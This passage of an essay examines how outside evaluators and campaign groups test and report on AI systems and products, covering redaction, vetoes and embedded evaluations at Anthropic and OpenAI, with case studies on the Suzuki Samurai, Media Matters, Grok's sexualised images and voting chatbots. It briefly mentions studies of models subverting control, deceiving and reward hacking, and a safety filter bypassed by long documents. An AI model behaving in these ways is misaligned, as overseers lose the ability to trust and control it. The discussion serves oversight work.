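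Time is another problem, since outside evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a new model. The PrepEval protocol, which AI Evaluation Digest described in February, might help, because the checklist evaluators follow during a project also becomes its documentation.

In most cases, evaluators don't have to do any of this yet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that institutions could make preregistration mandatory as the field matures. It points to the TOP guidelines on openness in research, which a committee proposed in 2015. Thousands of journals and organisations had adopted them by the time of a major update in 2025.

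### Details that should stay private

Some embarrassing facts are mixed with dangerous ones. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should withhold material on weapons or cyberattacks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and some test questions that developers could train on.

Evaluators can keep all of this private and still perform most of the duties. Publishing the number of questions about nerve agents, the number of answers that experts judged dangerous and the number of abandoned runs wouldn't reveal any chemistry. The Canadian guidance recommends that evaluators explain how they built and checked a sensitive dataset, possibly with invented examples, instead of releasing it. An evaluator that withholds a denominator on safety grounds should have to explain why disclosing it would be unsafe.

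Occasionally, publishing a result is itself dangerous. A report that one model is unusually helpful to people who want to grow pathogens also shows those people which model to use. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. Readers then have to trust the institute, but unlike the developer, it has no product to sell.

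To protect trade secrets, Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of the same report. The company and the body that oversees IVOs would get the full version. Panels that settle disputes would see the parts that concern them, and a business that uses the model would learn how it performs in its own setting. The public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. Kalkar and colleagues add that confidentiality shouldn't let a company suppress important findings, but this would be hard to enforce. The public statement would be more useful if it also gave the number of trials and listed any planned tests that weren't run, neither of which would reveal a trade secret.

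Test questions are a different case, because they are harmless but can lose their value once public. A developer may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model's score will then partly measure memory. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. The Canadian guidance says that holding back a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate many more like them. It suggests that impartial outside bodies keep a large share hidden.

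Keeping test questions secret helps less than one might expect. AI Evaluation Digest's February issue describes a study of 60 benchmarks, about half of which had become saturated, meaning their scores no longer distinguished the best models. Private test sets gave no robust protection against this. Once a test is out of use, an evaluator has little reason to keep hiding the questions, so the voting group could publish all its questions the day after the election.

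Until then, the group could keep a sealed record. It would put its plan, questions and transcripts in one file, run the file through a hash function (a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters), and publish only the string. Changing a single comma would produce a different string, so a regulator who received the file a year later could confirm that nobody had altered it. But the regulator couldn't tell from the string whether the file was complete, because the group could have left out the Spanish answers before sealing it.

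To find a missing run, someone has to check records that the evaluator doesn't control. Companies that sell access to models usually log each request for billing. If the group reports 1,500 English answers and the billing log shows 4,000 requests in the same fortnight, an outside checker can ask about the other 2,500. Pilot runs and debugging may explain most of them, but the 300 Spanish questions would also show up.

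The checker could also re-mark a random sample of the answers. If the group had marked 30 of one chatbot's 300 answers wrongly, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those mistakes about 96% of the time. Ideally the checker wouldn't share the group's convictions and would want to find errors.

This is harder for groups that pose as ordinary users, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate does. The company then holds the only independent log, and the group may not want to reveal which accounts were its own. The group could instead record its screen throughout the test and let an outsider watch all of it, including the parts where the chatbot behaved well.

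## How much of a hearing is the developer owed?

An outsider can regrade a sample of answers, but the company that built the chatbot can catch mistakes that no outsider would notice. For instance, it may know that a fault disabled web search on the day of the test. It also badly wants a better result. Careless's third rule is that advocacy journalists should not give opponents equal time but should not ignore them either, which leaves open how much of a hearing the developer should get.

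Journalists have a good reason to reject equal time. If a television programme gives five minutes to a climate scientist and five to someone who denies that people are warming the planet, viewers may conclude that experts are evenly split, when nearly all of them agree with the scientist. Critics call this false balance. Equal time also rewards people for disputing well-established facts, because a bare denial gets as much airtime as the evidence.

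Equal time would distort a test report in a similar way. Suppose the company disputes four of the 36 wrong answers in the invented voting test. If the report gave half its space to those four, readers might doubt the whole result, even though 32 wrong answers would remain if the company were right about all four. Developers also hardly need the space, because they publish their own test results at length when they release a model and have far more readers than a small nonprofit does.

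In other ways, a developer deserves more attention than an ordinary opponent. Supporters of the Anytown power plant could complain about the newspaper's series, but they couldn't stop a reporter from looking up the builder's record. An AI developer decides whether an evaluator gets more than public access, and for how long. It also knows which version of the model answered, what hidden instructions it had, and whether a filter blocked some of the model's replies, so some of the developer's objections will be right. An evaluator who never asks for them will publish avoidable errors.

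### Corrections, replies, redactions and vetoes

When a company asks to "review" a report, it could be asking for any of four powers, which have very different effects.

In a fact-check before publication, the evaluator shows the developer a draft, asks what is wrong with it, and then decides what to change. This improves accuracy and reduces independence only slightly, provided the company has a deadline and the evaluator records the changes the company requests. A company that can withdraw access may still exert some pressure without saying anything.

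A printed reply is the company's answer in its own words, published alongside the unchanged findings. This is what journalists usually mean by a right of reply. It makes the report more accurate only if it contains evidence, because a general assurance such as "We take safety very seriously" doesn't help readers interpret a 12% error rate.

Redaction removes secrets, such as customer data or details that would help someone build a weapon. It can prevent harm, but it doesn't make a report more accurate and often makes it less useful. How much it threatens the evaluator's independence depends on who decides what counts as a secret and whether the evaluator may tell readers what is missing.

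A veto lets the company block a finding or a whole report. It catches no errors that fact-checking would miss, and it can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments of a company's models, four of them unfavourable, and the company blocks three of those four. Readers will see seven reports, one of them (14%) unfavourable, when the true share was 40%.

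SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, separates these powers in its published rules. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

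This is a good rule, but it is hardest to apply when a sentence is both confidential and unfavourable. Suppose an evaluator such as SecureBio discovers that a safety filter misses a third of dangerous requests because it reads only the first page of a long document. The company could sincerely call the filter's design a trade secret, but the design also explains the failure. SecureBio could publish the failure rate without the cause, which would protect the secret and still warn the public.

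Giving the developer a hearing can expose the evaluator's secrets. To show that a grader made a mistake, the developer needs to see the question and the answer, but it could then train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this problem formally. The model owner and the evaluator each need some information from the other and want to keep some of their own private. If either needs what the other wants to hide, a simple exchange can't satisfy both. According to the paper, existing and proposed methods for secure evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

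SecureBio gives developers summary statistics, withholds the solutions to its private tests, and keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody. These measures make cheating harder, but they also make it harder for an honest developer to identify a wrongly marked answer. An evaluator could address this by having an outside expert re-mark the disputed answers without showing them to the developer.

### What the companies asked for

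In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who would be free to publish their main results "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Both phrases seem to rule out a veto by the developer.

But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, said the information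 evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property.

According to the two sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic responded that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But it reviews a new firm's reports, and must approve them, until the firm understands Anthropic's models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

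Anthropic's reply therefore confirms part of the story. A right to sign off a report is a veto, even if the company means to use it only against beginners' mistakes. It could catch those just as well by commenting on a draft. The evaluators most likely to face a sign-off rule also have the least experience of saying no. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. If the sign-off rule covers Accenture, Accenture depends on Anthropic for both its fee and its permission to publish.

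The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, though. By mid-November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who has seen one company's training methods can't easily forget them while advising the other. Having staff watch the evaluators would reduce this risk, but employees might then be less willing to share their concerns with an evaluator.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

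Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic said, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making," but added that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training. Its answer is to show this information to outside evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

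A Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

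As written, these terms protect METR's independence fairly well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can still require redactions. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. Repeatability is a weakness of embedded work, because an outsider who doubts a result that depends on internal systems can't rerun the test without similar access.

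METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a company can remove from a report without having a veto over it. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic's redaction rights covered any non-public information, which sounds much broader than a few narrow categories, so the assessment may have had its own terms.

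METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would most want to see this sort of evidence, since someone with different convictions might have interpreted it differently. Redaction isn't always this damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

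Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned about unseen evidence in September, before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. People can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the receipts partly because accountants follow agreed rules. Evaluators of loss-of-control risk have few such rules, so their verdicts are a much weaker substitute for the evidence.

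### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI set out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, including "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, such a period gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publicises it. This protects users, but without a firm end date the company can use the period to delay bad news.

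The four organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards for its actions. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. Transluce's staff will work on site and report to both OpenAI and the public.

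Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but a public reader should give more weight to a report written for the public than to findings from work done to help the company.

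Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.

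Apollo also accepted a restriction stricter than an ordinary right of reply. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a week. A newspaper that trusted the engineer could print the claim next to the company's denial. Apollo would have to find records of the failure or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn about the outage. The restriction would keep some gossip out of the report, but it would also give the company partial control over what its own employees can reveal.

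OpenAI said the access covered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Altman said outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".

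Apollo's earlier argument supports the critics. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 2026) argued that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee has, and that checks on a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo agreed to "scoped rules of access". The word "towards" in the title of its announcement suggests that Apollo knows scoped access isn't equivalent to an employee's. Limited access also makes it harder to give the developer a fair hearing, because an evaluator who can't check the developer's objection has to either accept it on trust or ignore it.

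### Rerunning the test

Some disputes can be settled by clearer wording. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up in its research thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, and readers can choose between them if they have the number.

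Other disputes are about whether the evaluator ran a fair test, and quoting each side does little to settle those. Suppose the company says the voting group tested its chatbot with web search off, while most people use it with search on. The group could ask its 100 questions again, three times each, with search on. It should also repeat the search-off test at the same time, in case the company has changed the model.

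Suppose the group then finds 15 wrong answers out of 300 with search on and 35 with it off. The company was right that search matters, since it cuts the error rate from about 12% to 5%, but the group was also right about people who don't use search. The overall rate depends on what share of voters' questions go to the version without search. If 20% do, it is about 6%. Only the company has that usage data, and it should publish the data if it wants readers to rely on the lower figure.

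An evaluator can't rerun everything, and a developer could raise objections indefinitely. Before agreeing to a rerun, the evaluator could reasonably require the developer to identify a specific fault and predict how fixing it would change the result. "Your test was unrealistic" would get a printed reply, while "with search on, the error rate will be below 6%" would get a rerun. The developer's preferred settings should be ones that real users have, or the report should at least say that they aren't.

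Kalkar and colleagues propose a more formal procedure for independent verification organisations. The evaluator would describe each serious deficiency and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The company could fix the problem, dispute the finding with reasons, or do some of each, and would document what it had done. The evaluator would then retest and check that the repair hadn't broken anything else. A panel of evaluators who took no part in the original assessment would examine any remaining technical dispute, and unresolved issues would stay visible in the record.

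Under this procedure, the company responds to final findings, so it can't quietly bargain over a draft. But the final report could then contain a simple factual error that SecureBio's early look would probably have caught. An evaluator could use both, with a short check of the facts first and a documented challenge afterwards.

Ideally, the two sides would agree on the test before either knows the result. Researchers call this adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised. Opponents design a study together, write down what each expects, and agree on which results would count against them. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting different results on whether people commit more strongly to goals they helped set. They designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as referee, and traced much of the disagreement to how the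 experimenters gave instructions. Latham's had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's had stated it curtly, a difference similar to one in prompting between AI evaluations.

The voting group and the company could do something similar by agreeing on 300 different questions, to be put to the chatbot with search on, and on how to mark the answers. The group would change its headline if the error rate was below 6%, and the company would drop its objection if it was above 9%. Anything in between would count as unresolved. With that many questions, a chatbot whose true error rate was 5% would almost never get more than 9% wrong, and one whose true rate was 12% would almost never get less than 6% wrong, so each side would be taking a real risk.

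Adversarial collaboration works poorly for some evaluations. A group that poses as an ordinary user can't warn the company beforehand, because the company might fix the answers being tested. The group could publish its test first and offer to rerun it jointly later. Companies can also stall over the design, and two sides that disagree about which risks matter may never agree on a question. Even then, readers would learn more from a list of the settings the sides couldn't agree on than from a hostile quotation from each.

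### Neutral people and neutral records

Careless's advice to use neutral sources is harder to follow in a dispute like this, because election offices don't know whether the chatbot had web search on and the company that does know isn't neutral.

A rival company would at least have the expertise to question the developer's account. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on a plan for two rivals to test each other's systems. Each company would have a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults. But each would also know that the other could retaliate for a harsh report, so both might soften their criticism.

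Other evaluators could act as referees, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, as METR's social ties illustrate. They think a neutral evaluator can have opinions about AI, provided it has no preferred finding and its commitments don't determine how it selects or interprets evidence. This standard seems right, but readers can't see whether a particular evaluator meets it.

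The company's automatic logs from the test are better evidence about the settings than a spokesperson's statement a month later, because nobody wrote them to win the argument. The company could still select or edit the logs before handing them over, which is a good reason to let an embedded evaluator retrieve them directly. A campaigning group without that access should say which facts it has only the company's word for.

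## What happened when organisations with a cause published tests?

A company that dislikes a published test can ask for a rerun, attack the testers in the press or sue them. Four disputes, over a car, a social network, an image generator and a set of language models, left enough evidence to show what the testers did and whether Careless's rules would have helped them. The car dispute is the oldest, and it provides the most evidence of how testers behave when they expect a bad result, because Suzuki's lawyers spent years collecting it.

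### The Suzuki Samurai

Consumers Union published *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, and campaigned for safer products. The press-freedom group RCFP quoted the president of Consumers Union defending the right of "an unbiased organization" to test products and "to speak out in the interest of safer products".

When Consumers Union tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, in 1988, it already had reasons to worry about the car. Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) mentions critical reviews in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and an NBC report that the Samurai tipped up dangerously. The organisation's own test car had also fallen onto its side at low speed while staff were breaking it in.

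The formal test imitated a driver swerving to avoid an accident. According to a Suzuki statement carried by The Auto Channel (2002), test drivers took the Samurai through the standard course 37 times without a tip-up and rated it the best of the sport utility vehicles in the group. Consumers Union then moved the cones to create a "short course", which it said had the same overall length but sharper turns (The Auto Channel, 2003). It also said that most vehicles that exceed their limits on this course slide sideways and knock over cones. The Samurai instead lurched onto two wheels at under 40 miles an hour, with outriggers fitted to stop it from falling over.

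The magazine reported that the Samurai "rolls over too easily" and rated it "Not Acceptable". Consumers Union was open about what it wanted. Its assistant director, David Berliner, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Safety and the Samurai* that "the only solution is to take it off the market" and that Suzuki should refund every owner. The organisation also released federal figures of 44 rollover accidents, 16 deaths and 53 injuries. Those numbers are alarming, but judging the risk also requires information such as how many Samurais were on the road and how often similar vehicles rolled over.

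Suzuki said that Consumers Union had rigged the test. A former employee claimed that the editorial director, Irwin Landau, had said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Staff cheered when the Samurai tipped up with the technical director, David Pittle, at the wheel. *Suzuki Entitled to Jury Trial in Consumers Union Suit* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reported that Suzuki counted 71 runs in all, more than rival vehicles got. The company could also cite the US road-safety agency, which had concluded in 1988 that the tests did "not have a scientific basis", according to a court ruling quoted by The Auto Channel (1999).

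Consumers Union answered that no one had told its employees to skew the tests, and that the staff had also cheered some of Pittle's runs in which the Samurai did not tip. It argued that later events had confirmed its findings: a British consumer organisation had found the same risk, several US states had sued Suzuki and settled, and more than 200 people had died in Samurai rollovers.

The 37 uneventful runs were less reassuring than Suzuki implied. A vehicle that tipped up in one emergency swerve out of 50 would be dangerous to drive, but it would get through 37 runs without tipping up almost half the time. A harsher course was therefore a reasonable way to look for a weakness. But the number of runs also matters. If two vehicles each tip up in 5% of runs, one that makes 71 runs has a 97% chance of tipping up at least once, while one that makes ten has a 40% chance. A fair comparison needs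 either the same number of runs for every vehicle or the rate of tip-ups per run.

A harsher course would also prove nothing if every tall vehicle tipped up on it. By June 2003, Consumers Union had good evidence that they didn't, having put 136 sport utility vehicles, minivans and pick-up trucks through the short course and singled out only three models, including the Samurai. But readers in 1988 had results for only the few vehicles in the original comparison.

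### Eight years in court

Suzuki sued in April 1996, not over the 1988 article but after *Consumer Reports* had brought up the Samurai again in its sixtieth-anniversary issue. To win, it had to show "actual malice", which in American law means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A trial judge dismissed the case. In 2002 two of three appeals judges revived it, ruling that a jury could infer from the evidence of "rigged" testing that Consumers Union had been reckless, though they did not themselves find that it had rigged anything. The third judge, Warren Ferguson, warned that on this reasoning any flaw in a consumer group's test could end up in court, as RCFP reported at the time.

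In May 2003, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc* (2003). Judge Alex Kozinski, joined by ten colleagues, dissented and relied heavily on what the 1988 article had told its readers. A careful reader of its roughly 6,500 words would have learned that the Samurai did well on the standard course, that Consumers Union then made the course harder, and that the Samurai did far worse than its competitors on the harder one. Kozinski found it "incomprehensible" that anyone could call such a candid review malicious. If this review had to go to trial, he wrote, determined lawyers could pick apart any useful product review.

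The U.S. Supreme Court's *Consumers Union of United States Inc v. Suzuki Motor Corp et al* (2003) is a one-line refusal to hear the case. The two sides settled in July 2004, before any jury had seen the evidence. Consumers Union paid nothing and retracted nothing. In a joint statement, part of which LACar (2004) reprinted, the two sides still disagreed about whether the test was valid. Suzuki recognised Consumers Union's "stated commitment for objective and unbiased testing". Consumers Union accepted that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", and said it had never meant that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving.

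Consumers Union also agreed not to mention the tests or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, though the magazine could still write about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. This concession was sensible because the organisation had used the Samurai result in several fundraising drives, as the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki to Get Trial on SUV Claims* had noted. The appeals court had thought a jury could consider whether Consumers Union hoped to gain financially. The organisation probably started out convinced that the car was dangerous, but it also had a conflict of interest once the result was bringing in donations.

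Careless's rule about embarrassing facts helped Consumers Union a great deal. The original 1988 article admitted that the Samurai had passed the usual test, and this awkward admission became its best defence. But it didn't protect the shorter version of 1996, which said that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". Few people who read that phrase would have looked up a 6,500-word article from eight years earlier. An organisation that repeats an old result needs to repeat its main qualification too, and in this case adding "in sharp turns on our harder course" would have been enough.

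The rule couldn't settle whether changing the test course was fair, either. Readers knew that Consumers Union had changed it after seeing a good result, but not what it would have done if a different vehicle had passed. A written plan might have settled this. It could have required, for example, that any vehicle that rolled over during breaking-in face a second, sharper course, and that every rival then make the same number of runs on it. Landau's alleged remark would still have been embarrassing, but it would have mattered much less.

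### Advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts

Media Matters for America is a liberal group that monitors American media for misinformation. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, Media Matters published articles about extremism on the site. One, in November 2023, showed screenshots of advertisements for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other companies next to pro-Nazi posts. X's chief executive had recently assured advertisers that they were protected from appearing beside toxic material. Several large advertisers then stopped spending on X, but Musk had also just endorsed an antisemitic post, so their withdrawal can't be attributed to the article alone.

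Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit", as the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts, and X sued in Texas within days. In its complaint, X mainly objected to how Media Matters had set up the test. X alleged that the testers used an account more than 30 days old, which avoided a filter on advertisements for new users. The account followed only 30 others, all extremists or big advertisers. According to X, the testers then scrolled and refreshed the page until they got the pairings they wanted, and saw 13 to 15 times as many advertisements an hour as an ordinary user. X complained that the article mentioned none of this.

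X also said that users had seen 5.5 billion advertisements on the day in question, and that fewer than 50, or fewer than one in 110 million, had appeared next to the posts in the article. It said the tester was the only person who had seen advertisements from IBM, Comcast or Oracle beside those posts.

Media Matters still calls the article "an accurate report on the platform's extremism" and the lawsuit meritless. X accepts in its complaint that the advertisements did appear beside the posts, which supports the narrowest version of the finding. One real exception is enough to disprove a promise of protection. Following extremists was a sensible way to look for one, since an account that followed only uncontroversial users would have been unlikely to find it.

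But many readers would have taken the screenshots to mean that such pairings were fairly common, and reporting the worst of ten prompts misleads in the same way. X's figure of one in 110 million looks much more precise but is no better as an estimate. It counts only the advertisements beside a handful of particular posts, as a share of all advertisements on the site, and leaves out those beside the extremist posts that Media Matters didn't capture. An advertiser would want to know what share of its advertisements appeared next to extremist material of any kind, which can't be worked out from either side's figures.

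Media Matters could have got closer by adding an ordinary account for comparison. Suppose each account had been shown 1,000 advertisements, with 20 beside pro-Nazi posts for the one that followed extremists and none for the ordinary one. The article could then have reported that X was selling advertising next to these posts and showing it mostly to people who had gone looking for them. The headline would have been duller, but advertisers who don't want to fund extremists would still have cared.

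Media Matters followed Careless's first rule well enough, since its politics were no secret. If X's description of the test is right, Media Matters broke the fourth rule by leaving out facts that would have helped X. Including them might not have prevented a lawsuit, given Musk's threat, but X would have lost its most persuasive complaint. Readers who know about the 30 accounts and the refreshing can decide what the screenshots are worth, but if they first learn these details from X's lawyers, they will reasonably wonder what else the article omitted.

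The litigation has gone on for years without settling any of this. X also sued in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked those cases, but an appeals court lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had by then spent millions of dollars on its defence. Earlier that year, a different appeals court had ruled in its favour, telling the Texas judge to reconsider moving the main case to California, as Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025) reported.

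In the Texas case, a federal judge ordered Media Matters on 23 April 2026 to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process, according to *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026). So nearly two and a half years after X sued, the parties were still fighting over documents, and no jury had considered whether the article misled anyone.

Governments also got involved. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Media Matters, which a federal judge in Washington halted in April 2024, and Media Matters has since sued the Federal Trade Commission. X lost a related case in March 2026, when a judge dismissed its claim that advertisers had organised an illegal boycott, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reported. That ruling was about competition law and doesn't bear on whether the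 test was fair.

### Three million images from Grok

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set out to estimate the number of these images. X had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, and a federal judge dismissed that case in March 2024.

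This time, instead of posing as a user, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted over 11 days and used AI to help classify them, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH's table, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, counts 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaling that share up to all the images gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images.

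The total isn't accurate to the nearest image. But a random sample of this size estimates a common category very well. Chance alone would move the 65% by less than one percentage point either way, which puts the total between about 2.97 and 3.03 million. This is a big advantage over the Media Matters test. CCDH sampled from all the images and published the denominator, so it didn't need to find the worst ones.

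Classification is a bigger source of error than chance, but it makes little difference to the main figure of 65%. If the software missed 5% of the sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 67%.

The estimate for children is much less reliable. CCDH estimated that around 23,000 sexualised images appeared to show children, based on only about 100 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If the software also wrongly put one in every 500 of the other images in this category, about 40 of the 100 would be errors and the true total would be nearer 14,000. A larger sample wouldn't fix this kind of mistake, so checking those 100 or so images carefully matters more than sample size. Even 14,000 would be appalling, but an organisation that publishes the estimate should show how far it could be wrong.

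A *New York Times* estimate of at least 1.8 million images, published the same day in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), also supported CCDH's main result. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because the *Times* counted only images of women, covered nine days instead of 11, and meant its figure as a minimum. Heise's *Analyses* treats the two as independent counts. The *Times* isn't a campaigning organisation, so someone who distrusts CCDH can use the lower figure and still conclude that Grok made sexualised images on an enormous scale.

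Both counts are of images, so they don't show how many people Grok undressed without consent. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of nobody in particular, and the images alone don't show what users requested. CCDH's table calls them "sexualized images", but MLex and Heise called them "deepfakes" in their headlines, a word that usually means fake pictures of real people. Although a campaigning group can't control other people's headlines, it can explain near the top of its report what the number leaves out.

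Before either estimate appeared, the company had already responded to the scandal by limiting image generation to paying users and then saying it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. Even if true, that wouldn't contradict CCDH, because an image of a child can be sexualised without being naked. To rebut the estimate, X would have needed to sample the same 4.6 million images and publish a different rate, which it was far better placed to do than CCDH.

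Some officials had also acted before the estimates came out. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations in mid-January, so the estimates can't have prompted them. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, four days after the estimates came out. The *Times* article went into the record of a US House Judiciary Committee hearing on 4 February. It is hard to say how much the estimates changed anyone's mind, since people could already see the images on X.

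CCDH did well on most of Careless's rules. Its cause was obvious, its denominator was public, and a neutral source came to a similar conclusion. That confirmation helped CCDH more than any disclosure about itself could have. But it was partly luck, because the images were public and a rich newspaper was also counting them. Most tests of AI models produce answers that nobody else has seen.

### Voting questions by the developers' door

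In early 2024 the nonprofit newsroom Proof News tested five language models on questions that American voters might ask. Proof News isn't a campaign group in the way CCDH is, but it stated its advice openly in the headline, *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI*.

The testers put 26 questions to each of five models and had more than 40 election officials and other experts judge the answers. The experts rated 66 of the 130 answers (51%) inaccurate and 40% harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with five inaccurate answers out of 26 (19%), followed by Anthropic's Claude with 12 (46%). Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral each had 16 (62%), and Google's Gemini had 17 (65%).

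Most of the models scored too closely to rank reliably. With only 26 questions, Llama 2's true error rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 78%, so a difference of one mistake does not show which model is better. GPT-4's lead is more convincing. Proof News also followed Careless's advice on neutral sources by using election officials as judges.

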